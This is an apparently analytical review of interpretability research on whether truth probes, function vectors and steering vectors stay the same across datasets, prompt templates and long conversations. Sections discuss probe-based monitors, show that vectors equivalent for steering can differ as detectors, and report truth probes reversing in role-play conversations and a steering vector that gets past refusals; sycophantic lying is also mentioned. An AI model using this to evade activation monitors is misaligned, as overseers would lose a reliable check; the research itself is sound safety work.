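Probes can fail to transfer because their training data are too narrow, even if the model has a general truth direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by training probes on more than 40 datasets at once. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on eight others, where chance is 50%. Training on the larger collection raised accuracy on kinds of task not in the training data to about 70%, 14 points higher than an earlier single-dataset probe.

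The variety of datasets mattered more than the amount of data, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results. This would be expected if each dataset adds its own component to the direction and these components partly cancel when the probe has to fit many datasets. Each dataset also has its own template, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of varying tasks from that of varying templates.

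Ying and colleagues argue that directions of different generality coexist in the same model, from ones that work for every kind of truth to ones that work for a single kind. Their data cover definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these generalise well to the others but not to sycophantic lies, in which the model replaces its own answer with the user's. A probe trained on all the data, including the sycophantic lies and the dishonest prompt, works well everywhere. The researchers take this to confirm that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes did not capture it.

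However, one probe can classify statements correctly in several domains even if those domains share no truth direction. Suppose truth moves activations along the first axis in one domain and along the second axis in another. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, but only by adding two separate directions. The same probe is useless in a third domain where truth moves activations along the third axis. The joint probe also has to rank true statements above false ones for ordinary facts and below them after the dishonest prompt, so it cannot simply represent whether a statement is true.

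Performance on domains left out of training is better evidence. By that standard, the transfer among the five ordinary kinds of truth strongly supports a shared component, and Liu and colleagues' 70% gives it modest support.

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions specific to one domain by removing four general directions from the activations and training new probes on what was left. The new probes still worked on their own domain, but their accuracy fell towards chance on the others. Steering with the domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced performance. The direction that classifies the widest range of statements may therefore have little influence on how the model arrives at its answers.

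## Does a task vector taken from one template work on another?

A function vector represents a whole task, such as naming a country's capital, rather than a property of a statement, as a truth direction does. Adding the vector to a model's activations can make the model do the task even when the prompt neither describes it nor gives examples. If a model had a single representation of each task, different prompts for the same task should yield nearly the same vector, and that vector should work in any template.

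### How to build a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024. Their method uses attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds its own output to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for countries and capitals.

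1. Write prompts with ten solved examples, such as Japan and Tokyo, followed by a new country in the form "Q: Egypt A:". Keep the prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Record the output of every head at the last token and average it over 100 of these prompts. Call this average $\bar a_j$ for head $j$.
3. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Japan might be paired with Santiago. The examples no longer show the task.
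4. Run a shuffled prompt again with the output of one head replaced by $\bar a_j$, and measure how much the probability of "Cairo" rises. Do this for every head, on 25 shuffled prompts.
5. Repeat all of this for other tasks and select the 20 heads with the highest average scores. The function vector for capitals is the sum of these heads' average outputs on the capital prompts.

With $\tilde p$ for the shuffled prompt and $y$ for the first token of the correct answer, the score and the vector are

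$$\text{score}_j = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_j := \bar a_j) - P(y \mid \tilde p), \qquad v = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top 20}} \bar a_j.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the output of one selected head raises the probability of the correct answer by 1.5 percentage points on average. Researchers use the same 20 heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. They add the task vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

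Unlike a difference of means, this vector is computed without subtraction, so it keeps anything the selected heads write for every prompt in the "Q: … A:" format, whatever the task.

### Examples and instructions rely on different heads

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to prompts that describe the task instead of giving examples of it. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and they used the five that worked best for each task. They replaced the shuffled examples with uninformative text of similar length and probability: random tokens, Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. They ran the comparison on 50 datasets and twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

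The prompts with instructions also end in "Q: Egypt A:", so the readout token is the same as in the prompts with examples. The two kinds of prompt also produce similar behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy was 85% with ten examples and 85% with the five best instructions.

The heads behind this behaviour mostly differ between examples and instructions. The two sets of 20 top heads have only 4 in common in the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and 7 in the two 3-billion-parameter ones. This is still far more than the average overlap expected by chance, which is 0.4 heads in the larger models (1,024 heads each) and 0.6 in the smaller ones (672 each). Davidson and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as partly overlapping, which fits these numbers.

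The length and wording of the instructions matter much less than whether the prompt uses instructions or examples. Instructions of up to 16 tokens picked out nearly the same heads as longer ones, such as a question about where a country's president or monarch usually lives and works. In the heads that examples and instructions share, activations from short and long instructions were also more similar to each other than to activations from examples. However, the activations for each length are averages over five instructions, which removes some of what is specific to each one, so comparing two single instructions might show a larger effect of wording.

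The cut-off at 20 heads may also make the overlap look smaller than it is. The top heads for examples have average scores 2 to 5 times as high as those for instructions, which suggests that the model spreads its processing of instructions over more heads. When many heads have similar scores, small measurement errors can change which heads reach the top 20.

Davidson and colleagues also measured how well the heads selected for one kind of prompt work for the other kind. The numbers are average increases in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

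| Model | Examples: example heads | Examples: instruction heads | Instructions: instruction heads | Instructions: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

They conclude that instruction heads are more useful for examples than example heads are for instructions, because the first score is 0.29 and the second is 0.18, and the rest of the table shows the same order. This is true in absolute terms, and most of their accuracy tests agree. But the order reverses when each score is divided by the score of the heads selected for that kind of prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, instruction heads reach 21% of the example heads' score on examples, while example heads reach 50% of the instruction heads' score on instructions.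 The other three models show the same reversal, though it is small in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence about which mechanism is more basic.

### Do the two vectors carry different information?

Davidson and colleagues found that vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare questions such as "Q: Egypt A:" from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They tested vectors from examples mainly on prompts with shuffled examples, where those vectors did even better. When they swapped the test prompts, both kinds of vector did worse, and vectors from instructions lost more. The swap doesn't test transfer alone, because shuffled examples steer the model toward wrong answers, while a bare question only leaves the task unspecified.

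Adding both vectors worked better than adding either one in all the main models except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The two vectors may carry different information, but adding both also shifts the activations further than adding one. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and for some models this helped about as much as adding both. The advantage of using both was clearer when they chose the best layer for each model or swapped the test prompts, so the larger shift probably explains only part of the improvement.

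Training also affects which vectors can be extracted. Instruction vectors were much more effective in instruction-tuned models than in base models. When Davidson and colleagues added a tuned model's vector to its base version, accuracy in three base models rose nearly to the level of the tuned ones, but in the two Llama-3.2 base models the effect was small or slightly negative. The first three can evidently use a better vector than their own activations yield.

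Davidson and colleagues' method did not find a common task representation, but they say they cannot prove that none exists. They also used a single layout for the question and answer, so their results don't show whether a vector still works when the template changes within one form of prompt.

### Eight templates for each task

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether task vectors transfer between templates, using 12 tasks with eight templates each. The templates for antonyms include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?", where {X} is the input word. Each task has 56 directed pairs, with one template used to extract the vector and another to test it. The study covers base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), which gives 4,032 directed pairs in total.

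Nadaf uses the term "function vectors" but extracts the vectors by difference of means rather than from selected attention heads. Each positive prompt contains five solved examples in the template, followed by a new word. Each negative prompt contains the same word in the same template, without examples. Nadaf records activations at the last token of 15 prompts of each kind.

The results below are for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and exclude three tasks (naming a category, spelling backwards and reversing sentiment) whose vectors had an accuracy below 0.10 even on their own templates.

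| Task | Accuracy without a vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 102% |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 74% |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 94% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 35% |
| Colour of an object | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 102% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 75% |
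| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 111% |
| Capital letters | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 81% |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 91% |

Eight of the nine tasks lose less than 0.10 in accuracy on a new template, and three of them gain slightly. English to Spanish loses 0.18. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that this loss is more serious than raw accuracy suggests. The model translates 56% of the words without any vector, so the vector adds 27 points on its own template and only 10 on others. Across the six models, the average loss for tasks with working vectors was between 0.02 and 0.06.

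Template style did not seem to matter. In all six models, transfer between two templates of the same style, such as two questions, was no better than transfer between templates of different styles. In the base version of Llama, average accuracy was 0.424 within styles and 0.438 across them. Nadaf's statistics for this comparison rule out a large advantage within styles, but they do not rule out one of up to about 6 points.

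### Weak vectors and awkward templates

Some templates give much better results than others, even when the vector is tested on the template it came from. For antonyms in the same Llama model, accuracy in this setting ranges from 0.10 for "{X} has the opposite meaning of" to 0.92 for "Given the word {X}, the antonym is". The low score could mean that the first template yields a poor vector, or that the model tends not to continue this sentence with an antonym no matter which vector is added.

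The comparison between same-template and cross-template accuracy avoids this problem. Write the accuracy of a vector from template A on prompts in template B as

$$\text{acc}(A,B) = m + s_A + t_B + i_{AB},$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $s_A$ is how good the vector from A is in general, $t_B$ is how easy template B is, and $i_{AB}$ is how well this vector suits this template in particular. Every template serves as source and as target equally often, so $s$ and $t$ contribute the same amount to both averages. The difference between the averages depends only on $i$. A small loss therefore means that vectors have little special advantage on their own templates.

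Nadaf's explanation of the loss for English to Spanish, that a few source templates yield weak vectors, is unconvincing. A vector that is weak on every template lowers the same-template and cross-template averages equally. The loss requires vectors that work well on their own template and poorly on others.

Nadaf also reports that a vector's accuracy on its own template correlates with its accuracy on other templates, at 0.80 to 0.93 in the six models. Nadaf concludes that poor transfer mostly comes from a poor vector rather than from incompatible templates. But these correlations appear to pool all tasks, and vectors for easy tasks naturally do well on every template. A correlation within each task would be better evidence that some templates yield better vectors than others.

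### The pilot study and Simpson's paradox

In an earlier pilot study by Nadaf, more similar vectors seemed to transfer worse between templates, the opposite of what one would expect. The study, described in a post that the moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected, covered three tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, with eight templates and 16 layers. In the base model, the correlation between the cosine similarity of two vectors and transfer accuracy was −0.572.

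This correlation is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the individual groups. It can arise from pooling a task whose vectors work with one whose vectors don't, as in the invented numbers below.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working task: cosine | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Working task: transfer accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
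| Failing task: cosine | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Failing task: transfer accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the working task, pairs with a higher cosine transfer better, with a correlation of 1. Accuracy is always zero in the failing task, which has the higher cosines, so the correlation across all six pairs is −0.86.

In the pilot, only the antonym vectors worked, with an average accuracy of 0.57 on their own templates. The vectors for capital letters and for reversing sentiment scored 0.00 and 0.02 but were more similar across templates. The correlations within the three tasks were −0.15, −0.10 and 0.25. Of the 438 cases with a cosine above 0.80 and a transfer accuracy below 0.40, 428 came from the two failing tasks.

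Nadaf suggests that failed vectors mostly contain traces of formatting, which are similar across templates. This is plausible, but the pilot doesn't test it. Nadaf also suggests that capital letters are hard for models because they process tokens rather than characters, but the later study's results don't fit this explanation. With new templates, vectors for capital letters averaged 0.41 accuracy in the same base model. The template "The uppercase version of {X} is" gave 0.90, while "{X} in uppercase is" gave 0.00. Whether a method appears to find a task vector can therefore depend on the template.

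### Does cosine similarity predict transfer?

With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation between cosine and transfer accuracy shrank to between −0.20 and 0.13, depending on the model. Nadaf then predicted transfer accuracy from the task alone, which explained 40% to 58% of the variance. Adding the cosine as a second predictor raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points.

Cosine similarity predicted transfer better for some individual tasks. For the colours of objects in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, its correlation with transfer was 0.59, which accounts for 35% of the variance. For first letters, the correlation was negative in four of the five models for which Nadaf reports it. The combined prediction uses a single slope for all tasks, so these opposite relationships partly cancel.

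These correlations don't show that cosine is useless in general. They appear to pool all the layers tested, which can hide a relationship in the same way as pooling tasks. In the pilot, Nadaf analysed each task and layer separately. Of these 48 groups, 9 had a significant positive correlation, 1 had a significant negative one and 38 had no significant correlation, so a weak positive relationship remains possible.

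The other reason is that the cosines barely vary, so they can hardly explain large differences in accuracy. Nadaf's counts imply that 83% of template pairs in the base version of Llama had a cosine above 0.80, and that between 59% and 90% did in the other models. These vectors are far more alike than Braun's steering vectors from different prompt formats, some of which were almost perpendicular.

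### High cosine and poor transfer

Nadaf also reports thousands of cases in which two vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but transfer accuracy was below 0.40, including 6,657 in the base version of Llama, or 74% of all pairs with a high cosine. This seems to contradict the good average transfer.

The contradiction comes mostly from how Nadaf counts failures. Each model has only 672 directed pairs of templates, so 6,657 failures are possible only if every layer counts separately, which gives 10,752 combinations for 16 layers. The averages in the accuracy table use only the best layer. A vector might transfer perfectly at layer 6 and still fail at up to 15 other layers, where it may not work on its own template either.

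The fixed limit of 0.40 also adds failures. In this model, vectors for synonyms, colours and first letters have an average accuracy of 0.36 on their own templates, even at the best layer, so most would count as failures even if they transferred without loss. Another 2,041 of the 6,657 cases come from the three tasks whose vectors hardly work. Excluding those tasks, as Nadaf does in a second count, leaves 4,616 cases but doesn't correct for the other two problems.

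A more useful count of failures would use one layer per task and include only pairs of templates where the vector extracted from the target template works and the vector from the other template doesn't.

### How far to trust the good average transfer

The transfer results come from one independent researcher, and the accuracies are probably somewhat too high. Nadaf tried at least eight steering strengths at every layer tested, using only 50 test prompts per template, and reported the best accuracy. With 50 prompts, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the best of more than 100 settings will often look good partly by luck. Choosing the layer and strength on one template and then using them on another would probably lead to a larger loss in accuracy than Nadaf reported.

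Choosing the best setting also weakens two of the other findings. Nadaf reports that steering lowered average accuracy in at most 1% of cases, but this selection would produce that result even if the vectors were useless. A useless vector has little effect at low strength, so its best setting would usually score at least as well as no vector. Part of the 10-point gain on other templates for English to Spanish may also come from the selection.

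A more basic problem is that every vector may include a general component for the presence of examples, since all positive prompts have solved examples and no negative prompts do. In a simple model, each vector is $d_T = e + k_T$, where $e$ is this general component and $k_T$ is everything that depends on the task or the template. If $e$ is much longer than $k_T$, vectors have high cosines across both templates and tasks. Nadaf doesn't report the cosines between tasks that would show how large $e$ is.

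The general component could also account for much of the steering effect. Every template names the task, in both the extraction prompts and the test prompts. "What is the antonym of hot?" already specifies that the answer should be an antonym, so the vector may only need to make the model give a one-word answer immediately, as the examples do. The capitals results fit this explanation. The base version of Llama answers only 8% of the bare prompts correctly but 84% after five examples, so it can evidently recall the capitals but often fails to give them in the expected form.

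Nadaf concludes that the vectors contain an instruction for the task rather than the answer. One reason is that translating a vector directly into output words gives unrelated fragments, even for vectors that raise accuracy above 0.90. But the instruction could be a general one to answer immediately, which would probably transfer well between templates.

Davidson and colleagues' experiments face less of this problem. Their test prompt "Q: Egypt A:" doesn't name a task, so the vector has to supply it, and their shuffled examples ensure that a head can't score highly just because the prompt contains examples. Nadaf could add the same control by using shuffled examples in the negative prompts. A quicker check would be to add the antonym vector to prompts that ask for capitals. If the model then names more capitals correctly, part of what transfers between templates is not specific to antonyms.

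## Is a concept direction a property of the model or of the prompt?

Even a vector that works in all eight of a task's templates may not represent the task. Calling a vector "the model's antonym direction" implies both that it doesn't depend on the prompt and that it represents antonyms. The first claim is difficult to state precisely and even more difficult to test.

In a trivial sense, every extracted direction is a property of the model, because the same model returns the same vector whenever it gets the same prompts. But this is a fact about the model and one template together. People usually mean something stronger, namely that there is a single vector $d$ such that every reasonable template $T$ gives

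$$d_T = a_T\, d + \varepsilon_T, \qquad a_T > 0.$$

Here $a_T$ allows the length to vary between templates, and $\varepsilon_T$ is sampling noise. If this holds, the cosine between the directions from any two templates is 1 after correction for noise.

Whether the claim holds depends heavily on which templates count as "reasonable". Researchers have to fix that set before they see the cosines, because otherwise they can always save the claim by excluding the templates that contradict it. The claim is probably false for a broad set, since truth probes trained on bare statements are nearly perpendicular to those trained on questions. It may be close to correct for a narrow set, such as differently worded questions that all end in "Answer:".

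### Weaker claims and what they predict

Several weaker claims are compatible with directions that differ between templates. They make different predictions.

| Claim | Cosine between templates | Transfer to a new template | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 after correction for noise | As good as a vector from the new template | Same effect at equal length |
| Shared component with template-specific additions | Above the level for unrelated concepts in every pair | Works, but worse as the additions grow | Works as far as the shared component drives behaviour |
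| Subspace of several directions | Any value, but vectors from many templates span few dimensions | Good between some templates and poor between others | One vector works on some prompts only |
| Set of vectors with equivalent effects | Any value | Can fail for detection | Same effect on every single prompt |
| Separate mechanisms for separate ways of asking | High within one way of asking, low between two | Good within one way of asking, weak between two | Disabling one mechanism leaves the other's vector effective |
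| Prompt artifact with no shared concept | No higher than for unrelated concepts, unless the templates share wording | At chance | No better than a vector for the wording alone |

More than one of these can be true of the same concept. For instance, models use mostly different attention heads for instructions and for examples, which suggests separate mechanisms, but the vectors from different instructions could still share a component.

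Cosines between vectors from pairs of templates can't show whether the vectors share a low-dimensional subspace or are unrelated, since values near zero are possible in both cases. Telling the two apart requires many templates. For example, if all the vectors lie in a three-dimensional subspace, a researcher can reconstruct the vector from a tenth template as a weighted sum of the first nine, which fails if the vectors are unrelated.

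*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) gives some support to the subspace claim. It attributes 42% of the variance in direction to real differences in how a concept appears across contexts, which a single vector cannot capture. Prompts seemed to matter much less, since giving less weight to those with strong interactions barely changed the steering vector's direction (cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original).

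That last result is weak evidence that each prompt would yield the same vector on its own, because averages of the same vectors can be similar even when the vectors themselves are not. In the earlier example, template A yields (1, 1, 0) and template B yields (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. Their plain average is (1, 0.5, 0.5), and an average weighted 60% toward A and 40% toward B is (1, 0.6, 0.4). The cosine between these two averages is 0.99.

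### Why behaviour cannot single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that no amount of steering can identify one vector as the model's representation of a trait.

1. A small addition changes the logits approximately linearly, by $\lambda J_x d$. The matrix $J_x$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which holds the gradient of that token's logit for prompt $x$.
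2. Some non-zero vectors $n$ have no effect on the logits, so $J_x n = 0$. These vectors form the null space of $J_x$.
3. For any number $\beta$, $J_x(d + \beta n) = J_x d$. The vectors $d$ and $d + \beta n$ therefore change the output in the same way, although they can point in very different directions.
4. If the output is the only evidence, nothing favours $d$ over $d + \beta n$.

The algebra is correct, so the conclusion holds if the premises do. The first premise restricts the result to small interventions, and Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the exact, nonlinear case to future work.

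The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which isn't among the paper's three formal assumptions. The paper assumes that the later layers are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different amounts of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering can affect the output at all. None of these assumptions guarantees a null space. Because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the activations have only a few thousand dimensions, every direction could have some effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank is much lower than the number of dimensions, so most directions have very little effect. In that case, $d$ and $d + \beta n$ are only nearly equivalent, and a large enough $\beta$ makes the difference visible.

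The third step also needs the same $n$ to be invisible for every prompt, because $J_x$ changes with $x$. Suppose the activation has three coordinates, and the output depends on the first two for one prompt and the last two for another. Each prompt has a null space, but no direction is invisible for both. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that only the overlap of the null spaces counts. They expect it to stay large because the model's weights, rather than the prompts, determine which directions are invisible, but they don't measure it. If each prompt made 57 of 4,096 dimensions visible and these were unrelated between prompts, 72 prompts would be enough to leave no direction that is invisible for every prompt.

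The last step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the researcher can read the activations at one layer, which is enough to tell $d$ from $d + \beta n$, but their formal definition of equivalence compares only the outputs. A difference of means also selects one vector from the activations without using the outputs. The argument therefore limits what a successful steering experiment can prove, but it doesn't limit what an extraction method can determine.

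### Experiments with perpendicular additions

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector as the difference in mean middle-layer activations between the two sides of 50 prompt pairs. They steered with this vector alone and with a random perpendicular vector added to it, and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's $d$, the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation, and treated the sets as equivalent if $d$ was below 0.2.

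With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. These small differences may not be evidence of a null space, because the added vectors had a length of 1 and the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector is 10 units long, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, so the outputs would probably be similar even without a null space.

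A separate test added perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measured how far they moved the next-token logits. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, they moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did, so adding them clearly changes the output. They may still leave the trait unchanged, since they can alter word choice in ways unrelated to politeness, but leaving the trait unchanged is a weaker kind of equivalence than the one in the proof.

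Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasise that, in the same test, adding a perpendicular vector disturbed the logits 27% to 53% less than using a random vector of equal length. However, the random vector replaced the steering vector instead of being added to it, so the distance measured for it also includes the effect of removing the steering vector. If the two effects are independent, their squares add. For formality in Llama, the steering vector moved the logits by 119 and the perpendicular vector by 64, so a random vector with the same effect as the perpendicular one would give a distance of 135. The reported distance is 137, and the same calculation comes within 15% of the reported value in all ten cases. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that perpendicular vectors disturb the logits less than random ones.

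The paper also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the outputs differed by no more than about 0.25. Both vectors may belong to a large equivalent set, or neither may have changed the trait much at the strength used. The second explanation is worth checking because vectors with a cosine of −0.54 seem to have the same effect, and the paper's tables don't report how far steering moved the trait scores from those of the unsteered model.

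On prompts similar to those used for extraction, adding a perpendicular vector produced a difference (Cohen's $d$) of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above the paper's threshold. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for those traits. But Cohen's $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should make it smaller.

The experiments add little to the algebraic argument. Braun's results are evidence against strict equivalence between vectors from different prompt formats. Equivalent vectors must have the same effect on every question, but some of Braun's pairs had effects that were negatively correlated across questions.

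### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for one behaviour

Researchers have found perpendicular vectors that have similar effects on a model. They started with a vector at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat that made the model answer in programming code, even to a request it would normally refuse. They then used gradient descent to search for a vector that was perpendicular to the first but produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. They repeated the search, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones. Most of the first 800 or so vectors, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, made the model write code.

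It is tempting to conclude that the model has 800 representations of code, but one direction may be enough to explain the result. Suppose the model writes code whenever its activation moves far enough along a unit vector $g$. For $m$ mutually perpendicular vectors with cosines $c_i$ to $g$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i^2 \le 1,$$

so 800 of them can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035. The new vectors were about 20 units long, which gives each a shift of 0.7 along $g$. The original vector had a length of 7 and would need a cosine of only 0.1 to produce the same shift.

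This explanation fits the findings that the new vectors tested at a length of 7 no longer produced code and that averages of several vectors did once the researchers scaled them back up. But it also implies something doubtful. The cosines of random vectors in this space have a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should reach a cosine of 0.035 and make the model write code. If they don't, something nonlinear must be involved.

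A cosine of zero between two steering vectors doesn't show that they act on different concepts. The result also doesn't explain why templates yield different vectors, because an optimiser found these vectors by searching for orthogonal ones, whereas the activations determine a difference of means.

### Equivalent for steering, different for detection

A steering vector works by changing what later layers compute, whereas a monitor uses the projection $h \cdot d$ of the current activation $h$. Suppose adding a direction $n$ to the activations has no effect on the model's output. Replacing $d$ with $d + \beta n$ still changes the monitor's score by $\beta\, h \cdot n$. This is harmless only if $h \cdot n$ is the same for every activation, which the lack of effect on the output doesn't guarantee.

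Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate the null space with three-dimensional activations in which only the first two coordinates affect the output. To extend this example to monitoring, let the first coordinate be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let the third be 1 for long prompts and −1 for short ones. The directions $d = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d' = (1, 0, 2)$ steer identically because adding either one changes the output by (1, 0).

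| Statement | Activation | Score with $d$ | Score with $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, short prompt | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| True, long prompt | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| False, short prompt | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | −3 |
| False, long prompt | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 |

With a cut-off at zero, $d$ classifies all four statements correctly and $d'$ only two. The AUROC is 1 for $d$ and 0.75 for $d'$. The cosine between the vectors is 0.45. No steering experiment could show which is the better monitor.

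Two vectors can also give the same scores but steer differently. All four activations have a second coordinate of 0, so a monitor using (1, 5, 0) gives the same scores as one using $d$, but steering with (1, 5, 0) changes the output by (1, 5). Two vectors are interchangeable as detectors if they differ only along directions in which the activations don't vary. They are interchangeable for steering if they differ only along directions that later layers ignore.

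This affects Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space. They computed the covariance of activations from 200 prompts, counted the directions with noticeable variance (57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen), and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But the covariance shows where activations vary, so the remaining directions are the ones that don't matter for detection on those prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not confirm that these are the same directions that leave the output unchanged. The estimated null space would have been large for any model, because activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions.

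Experiments on real models also suggest that probing and steering work best with different vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the two uses for three concepts in three models, and also translates directions from one model's activation space into another's. Probes kept most of their accuracy after translation. Differences of means lost more of their steering effect in most pairs of models, although the translation itself may have caused part of that loss. However, in two of the models, a probe for whether the model doesn't know an answer steered almost as strongly as the difference of means. The paper recommends testing how well a probe's direction steers before using it to steer.

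"Property of the model" can therefore mean different things for monitoring and for steering. A set of equivalent steering vectors may be enough for someone steering a model, but someone building a monitor has to know which vector in the set to use.

### One curved representation or different computations?

Braun interprets the vectors from the seven prompt formats as different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation. For example, suppose a behaviour moves the activation along a circle, so that strength $\theta$ corresponds to the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The negative and positive examples lie at 0° and 40° in template A, and at 60° and 100° in template B. Each template's difference of means is the straight line from its negative point to its positive point. The two lines are at an angle of 60°, so their cosine is 0.5, even though both templates express the same behaviour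 on the same curve.

This interpretation also explains why steering is unreliable in every format. Adding a constant vector moves all activations in the same direction, but on a curve the right direction depends on where the activation starts. A curve would also explain why the differences between paired activations point in different directions in Braun's badly steered datasets. The lengths of these differences, relative to their average, vary about as little as in the datasets where steering works well.

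The directions would also disagree without a curve if the pairs in a dataset expressed several distinct behaviours, or if the letter of the answer mattered more than its content. Braun describes the evidence as correlational and notes that nobody can currently control a model's true representation of a behaviour to test causation.

The competing interpretation is that changing the prompt changes what the model computes, as Braun also suggests for prompts with and without an appended answer. The vectors would then represent two different variables that share a label, rather than two parts of the same curve.

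Both interpretations predict low cosines and similar average steering effects, so more comparisons of that kind will not distinguish them. An experiment on the later layers could. A researcher would keep the questions and the readout token fixed, extract one vector from an instruction and another from worked examples, and find the attention heads and other components through which each vector changes the answer. The researcher would then disable the components that the first vector depends on and steer with the second. If the vectors approximate a single representation that the same later components use, the second should lose its effect too. If they represent different variables, the second should still work.

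A second test is to check whether the activations lie on a single curve. If they do, the local direction depends on where an activation lies, not on which template produced it. Progressively stronger instructions should then move the activations along the curve and gradually rotate the extracted vector. Where activations from two templates lie close together, directions computed from those examples alone should agree. If they still differ, a single curve cannot explain why the templates give different directions. Braun's thesis includes neither test, and the results could well differ between behaviours.

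### Directions in the course of a conversation

A long conversation is also a kind of template, and it can change what a fixed direction measures. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They followed yes-no questions about basic facts with "Yes" or "No" and trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer. They then asked held-out questions at different points in a conversation. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then summed the differences. A negative total means the probe tends to score wrong answers above right ones.

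In the first conversation, the model was told that it was "opposite day" and given a few examples of reversed answers. The total soon became negative. This may be because the probe had detected which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the true answer whether or not the model was supposed to reverse it.

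Even this probe failed in other conversations. In one, about whether the model is conscious, the scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed after a few turns. In another, the model made claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god, and the scores for related questions also reversed. Scores for unrelated facts stayed roughly the same. The scores changed in much the same way whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had inserted a finished script. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. When the script had two models argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth.

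Lampinen and colleagues kept the truth direction fixed and measured how the activations moved along it, so their results don't show that the direction itself rotates. It still separated true from false for unrelated facts, which suggests that it remained meaningful while the model's treatment of the topic changed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role the conversation calls for. A direction could therefore be a stable property of the model in the strict sense and still be unsafe as a lie detector.

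Comparing the original direction with one extracted late in the conversation, from the affected questions only, would clarify what happened. If the two point in opposite directions, the model still uses the same axis, but these answers lie at the other end. If they are nearly perpendicular, the model represents the topic differently.

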